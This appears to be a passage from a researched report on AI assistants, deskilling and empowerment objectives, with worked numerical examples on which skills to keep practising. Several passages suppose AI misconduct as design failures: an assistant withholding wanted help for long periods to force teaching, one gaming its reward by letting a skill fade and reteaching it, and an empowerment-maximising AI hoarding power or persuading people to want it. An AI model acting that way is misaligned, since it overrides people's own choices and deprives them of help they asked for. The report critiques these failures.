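The benchmark is weaker evidence about learning. Teo and colleagues tested learning by having the student model read the earlier exchange before trying a similar problem. This made no reliable difference, but neither did reading the earlier problem without any help. A language model rereading a transcript may also learn very differently from a person. Teo and colleagues mention training assistants to maximize empowerment as a possible remedy. The Empower coding assistant learns when to stop, but its stopping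 point isn't directly tied to what the programmer needs to practice.

### Learning modes and who uses them

AI companies now offer modes that teach. According to Glasp's *AI Study Modes Compared* (2026), Anthropic launched Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT that July, and Google launched Guided Learning for Gemini in August. By June 2026, all three were available to ordinary users. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes study mode as instructions that make ChatGPT guide people step by step and check their understanding.

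OpenAI tested study mode in a randomized trial with more than 300 college students. Those who had it scored about 15 percent higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used web search and videos with no AI. There was no clear difference on a neuroscience exam, perhaps partly because technical problems cut into study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the teaching instructions helped or whether any chatbot would have done as well.

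Even a good learning mode doesn't help people who leave it off. *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* (2025), an educator's early test, points out that a frustrated or bored student can switch back to the regular mode. The educator asked for help with one literary term and got a string of questions and a quiz before having a chance to reply. OpenAI planned to publish usage data, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* reported, but its account of the trial mentions only that students varied in how much they used the mode, not how many people use it.

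The evidence about what people would choose is indirect. *Ask for a hint, not the answer*, an online lesson about using AI, describes a study in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best reduced their overreliance on AI. In the chess study, though, 40 percent of the players with the button said they would choose "no tips" for future training, the most popular answer in that group. People may dislike a restriction while stuck on a problem but still want it when they plan ahead.

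OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes a plan to train the teaching behavior into the company's main models, which would remove the need to choose. That would reach people who never open a settings menu, but it could annoy those who just want the task done.

### What an empowerment objective would need

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would probably give chess players the button, because it adds an option and players who had it did better in training games at first. But *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a model in which, if AI is tempting and self-control takes effort, having AI available can lower a person's welfare even if they never use it. Measures of empowerment don't include that effort, so they would not capture this harm.

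They could still count the lost skill if the assistant had a model of learning. The model would have to predict how much a person learns from a hint, an answer or an explanation, given what they can already do. It would also have to predict how the person's behavior changes. An assistant that expected players to keep making 5 requests per game would badly underestimate the damage from the button.

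With such a model, even an assistant that counted only performance in training games would value the button less. INSEAD Knowledge reports that players without it steadily improved and eventually matched those who had it in those games, so a patient assistant would give the button's temporary advantage less weight. But if the two groups end up performing equally well, their training scores don't reflect that one group can do more alone. The objective therefore also has to include later unassisted competence.

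The mathematics trial gives a rough idea of how much value is enough. If scores are treated as success rates, the exam gap between GPT Tutor and GPT Base is about 0.5 bits of unassisted power. With a chatbot that makes no errors, hints would reduce power during practice by only about 0.1 bits. With these figures and a discount factor of 0.9, hints are the better choice in the small model when the loss rate is above about 0.2 percent. The threshold for the full lesson is 0.79 percent.

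A designer who doesn't want to rely on the loss rate could add a separate term to the objective:

Power with the assistant now + w × power without the assistant in each later period

At the same discount factor, a weight w of just over 0.02 is enough to make hints the better choice if the half bit lasts forever. If it lasts only one period, w has to be above 0.22. The trial tested students right after practice, so its results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

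The term should measure how much people can do alone rather than how much they improve. An assistant rewarded for every improvement but not penalized for decline could let a skill fade and then teach it again to earn more reward.

To apply this term, an everyday assistant would need something like the occasional unaided tasks that Huang and Vishnoi recommend. The chess platform used test games and quizzes for this. Asking people how much they have learned isn't enough, since the students who used GPT Tutor were wrong about it.

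## When is it better to let a skill go?

An objective with a separate term for unassisted competence gives an assistant some reason to teach almost any skill, including ones the person will never miss. But people have limited time to learn. The break-even thresholds for teaching account for the help a person gives up during a lesson, but not for what else the person could have learned in that time.

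People have always let skills go, often without much harm. Ferdman (2025) is very worried about reliance on AI, but accepts in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that losing the ability to hunt, weave baskets or write code may be innocuous, because technology frees time for other skills. In *‘Deskilling’*, Rao quotes a warning from The Atlantic against being sentimental about abilities that took a lot of work to acquire. The effort someone once put into a skill is no reason to spend more time on it now.

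### Every lesson displaces another

Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models a school that divides students' time between two skills. AI makes one skill easier to teach, so the school spends more time on it. But AI can also do the work the skill is for, which lowers the wages the skill will earn. A school that considers only the easier teaching spends too much time on the skill, and the mistake grows as AI spreads.

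This depends on AI being best at teaching the same skills it replaces. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help teach various skills, and had a language model rank the same skills by how easily AI could take them over. The two rankings were moderately correlated (a rank correlation of 0.38 across 90 skills). The evidence is thin, since each skill had fewer than two ratings on average and both rankings may just reflect popular beliefs about AI.

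Still, an assistant could easily make the school's mistake. It might teach a person routine programming because it correctly predicts they will learn it quickly, when an hour on something AI does badly would have been more useful. Peterson adds that an intermediate level may be the worst place to stop, because intermediate programmers compete directly with AI, while basic programming helps people work with AI and advanced programming goes beyond what it can do.

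Peterson measures the value of a skill in wages, though. Even if AI has made a skill worthless in the job market, a person may need it when AI is unavailable. His argument is therefore weaker where access to AI is unreliable.

Doing tasks for people also frees their attention. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), decision-makers in difficult situations should in many respects prioritize whichever system frees most of their judgment for other things. They may, however, always hand over the same narrow task first and lose that skill entirely, and the paper offers no sure way to prevent this. But if it is their least useful skill, losing it may be the right outcome.

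A person can stop practicing a skill and still keep some of it. In the model by Singh and colleagues, the firm gives no practice to workers who would still be good enough for emergencies after getting rusty. An assistant could likewise skip driving practice for a person who learned to drive decades ago and now rarely needs to.

### What happened with calculators

When calculators entered classrooms, critics warned that students would lose the ability to do arithmetic. Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes*, though critical of relying on AI, reports that research on calculators was generally reassuring. Students who had calculators over a long period used a wider range of problem-solving approaches. This fits the idea that handing over routine work leaves more attention for the rest of the problem.

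A wider range of approaches doesn't show that students could still do long division by hand. Perhaps many of them couldn't, but it rarely mattered, because calculators are cheap, work without an internet connection, and keep working when another one breaks. Most people are very unlikely to need arithmetic when they have no calculator.

Calculators also leave the student to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can decide that too, so a student who uses one may get no practice at any part of the problem. The calculator case is good evidence for letting a skill go when the tool is dependable and the person still does the harder thinking, but it is weaker evidence about assistants that can do the whole task.

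### People who cannot learn the skill, or would rather not

A person with a spinal cord injury might eat with the help of a robot arm. If no amount of practice will let them hold a spoon, a lesson adds zero bits of unassisted power, however likely the robot is to break down. A second robot or a caregiver on call would protect them much better.

An assistant could go badly wrong if it estimated learnability as the driving-lesson method does, from the gap between a person's performance with and without help. If someone can never do a task alone, such as eating with a spoon, that gap never closes, so the assistant could keep trying to teach it forever.

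A harder case, also invented, is someone who can get dressed alone in 90 minutes, or in 15 with a robot's help. Dressing alone keeps the skill in practice, but the robot saves 75 minutes a day, or about 450 hours a year, which the person could spend at work or with friends. Disability-rights advocates have long argued that independence means having control over one's life, which may require a lot of help. Goal-attainment power is higher when a person reaches goals faster, so it includes part of the benefit of the robot's help.

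Other people could learn a skill easily but don't want to. Someone who hates cooking and likes gardening has a good reason to let a machine make dinner. An assistant that ignores what people want can't take this reason into account.

### An assistant that insists on teaching

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake to letting skills fade, by valuing unassisted competence so highly that it withholds help. Suppose the assistant gives unassisted and assisted power equal weight (w = 1) and will never disappear. As in the small model, its help is worth 4 bits in each period, and training gives a novice 3 bits of unassisted power.

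With a discount factor of 0.9, this assistant would be willing to withhold all its help for five periods to train the person, and with a discount factor of 0.99, for 55 periods. The person would give up months of help for a skill they will never need. If the skill faded without constant practice, the assistant might never stop withholding help. At a discount factor of 0.9, any w above 0.74 would justify withholding 2 bits of help in every period to keep the 3 bits of skill.

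A more reasonable w would reflect how often the person has to manage alone. If the AI is unavailable a fraction p of the time, the person's average power is (1 − p) times their assisted power plus p times their unassisted power. This corresponds to a w of p / (1 − p), or about 0.05 if the AI is unavailable 5 percent of the time. A designer who chooses a much larger w is assuming that the skill has value beyond its use as a backup. That may be true, but the person should have a say in that judgment.

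A person's own choices can also conflict with a measure of their options, as when the family in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* decides to have a child. Choices about learning can create the same conflict. A violinist who practices six hours a day gives up the chance to become good at many other things, and an assistant that maximizes options might keep suggesting that the violinist study other subjects, such as accounting.

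Some defenders of empowerment think that such conflicts mostly disappear over a long enough time, because health, knowledge and money help with almost any long-term aim. They argue that an AI can therefore serve most of what people value by increasing their long-term power, without having to learn their values in detail.

Critics object that people want to use their power as well as have it. An AI that aimed only to make someone powerful might encourage them to save money and never spend it, or persuade them to want power for its own sake. People also give up options on purpose, as protesters do when they tie themselves to a tree. Defenders concede part of this and suggest using learned human values for short-term choices and empowerment for long-term ones. But it is hard to say where the short term should end. An assistant that plans too far ahead hoards power, while one that doesn't plan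 far enough misses the benefits that made empowerment attractive.

The critics seem to be right about skills. A musician who kept practicing scales to preserve their options and never played a piece would have missed the point of learning music. The defenders' view gives little reason to teach anyway, because they expect that an AI far more capable than people could usually increase a person's power more by improving itself than by training the person.

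### Skills that may be too important to lose

The case for letting skills go assumes that one skill can make up for another. The philosopher Shannon Vallor challenges this assumption for moral skills, which people develop through practice and need for good judgment. If machines take over the situations where people practice making moral decisions, people may get worse at making them. Ferdman uses Vallor's term "arts of personhood" for the abilities at risk.

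Ferdman distinguishes ordinary skills from core human capacities, which include thinking and making judgments, forming relationships, being creative, and persevering with something difficult. Losing a skill like basket-weaving may be harmless, but in Ferdman's account a person with weak core capacities has a worse life, even if machines provide everything they ask for. Ferdman compares climbing Mount Everest with reaching the summit by helicopter, which gives the same view but skips the climb, where most of the value lies.

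Heitzig and Potham cite Vallor and Ferdman for the concern that automated decisions can gradually disempower people, but their own measure captures only part of it. If the goal is to be on the summit, taking a helicopter achieves it as well as climbing does, and faster. A designer could list "having climbed the mountain" as a separate goal, but would have to do the same for every activity people value for its own sake.

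*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts robot vacuum cleaners and pocket calculators but objects to asking a language model whom to date or having it write one's first academic essay. It argues that people should keep the skills they need to make informed decisions about their own lives, those that support democratic decision-making, and those that AI cannot simulate, such as moral thinking. One of its arguments, based on the right to an open future, seems most persuasive for children, who don't yet know which skills they will want.

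These distinctions are hard to apply. Ferdman lists coding among the skills that people might harmlessly lose, but coding is how some people practice careful reasoning. Whether they can lose it harmlessly depends on whether they reason carefully elsewhere. Ferdman agrees that someone can leave planning to an assistant if this lets them exercise their capacities in other activities. But the same assistant may take over those activities too. Unlike a washing machine, which removes one chore, an assistant that writes, plans and gives personal advice may leave few ordinary occasions for practice.

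Ferdman argues that only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase borrowed from another philosopher, could prevent this by using their assistants less. People can already ask a chatbot to make them more independent, but few are likely to do so while it keeps offering to do everything. For example, the chess players used a hint button more and more, even though they knew it hurt their learning.

Ferdman also calls the problem structural because people learn to value a skill from others who have it. If most people stop writing for themselves, a child may never meet anyone who thinks that writing well is worth the trouble. One person can let a skill go with little effect on anyone else, but if millions of people do, the skill becomes harder for everyone to learn. An assistant that plans for a single user would not take this shared harm into account.

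Ferdman's remedy is to change the environment. Designers could present assistants as a way to practice planning, limit session length, and encourage people to talk to each other. These changes have some of the same problems as an assistant that insists on teaching. A time limit that helps a student may be a serious obstacle for the person who needs help to get dressed. Adjustable defaults would be safer than fixed limits, although Ferdman might reasonably answer that many people will change the defaults.

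In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) disagrees with Vallor about what causes ethical deskilling. He thinks the most likely cause is technology changing what institutions can do, rather than individuals failing to develop the right moral traits. If he is right, teaching individuals would do little to solve the problem.

### Ten hours and four skills

Someone who accepts that some skills have to go still needs a way to choose. Suppose a person has ten hours a month for practice and four skills to keep up. A simple rule is to rank the skills by

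Value per hour = power saved if the AI is missing × chance that it is missing / hours of practice

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The person has sixteen goals, each depending on one of the four skills. Each skill has its own AI tool or device, which always succeeds when available. When one tool is missing, the person has to pursue the goals that depend on that skill without help.

Six of the goals, for example, depend on writing. The person succeeds at these alone 90 percent of the time when in practice and 50 percent when out of practice. If the writing tool is missing, the other ten goals still contribute 1 each to the sum of squared success rates in goal-attainment power. The sum is therefore 10 + 6 × 0.9², or 14.86, with practice and 10 + 6 × 0.5², or 11.5, without it, so practice preserves log₂(14.86 / 11.5), or 0.37 bits. With a 5 percent chance that the tool is missing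 and five hours of practice a month, each hour is worth about 0.0037 bits.

| Skill | Goals that depend on it | Success alone, out of practice and in practice | Chance that the tool is missing | Hours of practice a month | Bits saved if the tool is missing | Value per hour, in thousandths of a bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 | 50%, 90% | 5% | 5 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Finding the way | 4 | 40%, 90% | 2% | 2 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
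| Programming | 4 | 10%, 80% | 5% | 8 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 60%, 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The person should keep up writing and navigation, which together take seven hours. Programming would save more power each month than navigation, but it takes eight hours and would leave too little time for writing. Arithmetic would fit into the remaining three hours, but it is worth so little that almost any other use of the hour it takes would be better.

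The ranking changes if all the tools disappear at once. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* considers an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. If that were the only risk, every tool would be equally likely to be missing, and the ranking would be finding the way, arithmetic, writing and programming. Arithmetic rises to second because it takes only an hour to keep up and the reliability of calculators no longer counts against it. But if the chance of a pulse is only 1 in 10,000 each month, adding it to the ordinary risks leaves arithmetic last, unless the tools would be gone for a long time.

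The rule also works for people who can't learn a skill, because the skill's value per hour is zero if practice wouldn't improve their success rate. But it doesn't account for what people care about, because it weights every goal equally. Someone who loves programming should probably ignore the table, so an assistant should offer such a ranking as advice and let the person overrule it.

### Checking the AI's work

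The table counts a skill only when the AI is unavailable, but some skills are useful while it is working. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) includes evaluating and editing an AI's output among the skills that workers may develop, or fail to develop, as they use it.

Suppose the AI gets 5 percent of the writing and programming goals wrong, and the person could reduce this to 2 percent by using the three hours a month that were left over to practice checking its work. The person's power while the AI is available would then rise by about 0.055 bits. That is much less than writing practice saves when the writing tool is missing, but the person gets the benefit about 95 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Practice at checking is therefore worth about 17 thousandths of a bit per hour, more than four times as much as writing practice. The AI's mistakes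 also change the values in the table, but by less than a tenth.

If the AI got only 1 percent of those goals wrong, and checking still caught three fifths of the mistakes, an hour of checking would be worth 3.4 thousandths of a bit, slightly less than an hour of writing. But the formula treats every mistake as equally bad, and people would have more reason to learn to check an AI's medical advice than its restaurant recommendations.

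Checking work well may also require some ability to do it. Work Shift describes research at an accounting firm in Finland where relying on automation made staff complacent and less able to assess the system's output. In the example, the person who stops programming may gradually lose the ability to notice bad code. If programming practice also provided a quarter of the benefit of checking, its value would rise from 1.7 to 3.3 thousandths of a bit per hour, more than the value of finding the way. The person still wouldn't have eight hours for it without giving up writing. They might do better to stop programming and spend some of their checking time reading code, so that they can still tell when the AI has made a mistake.
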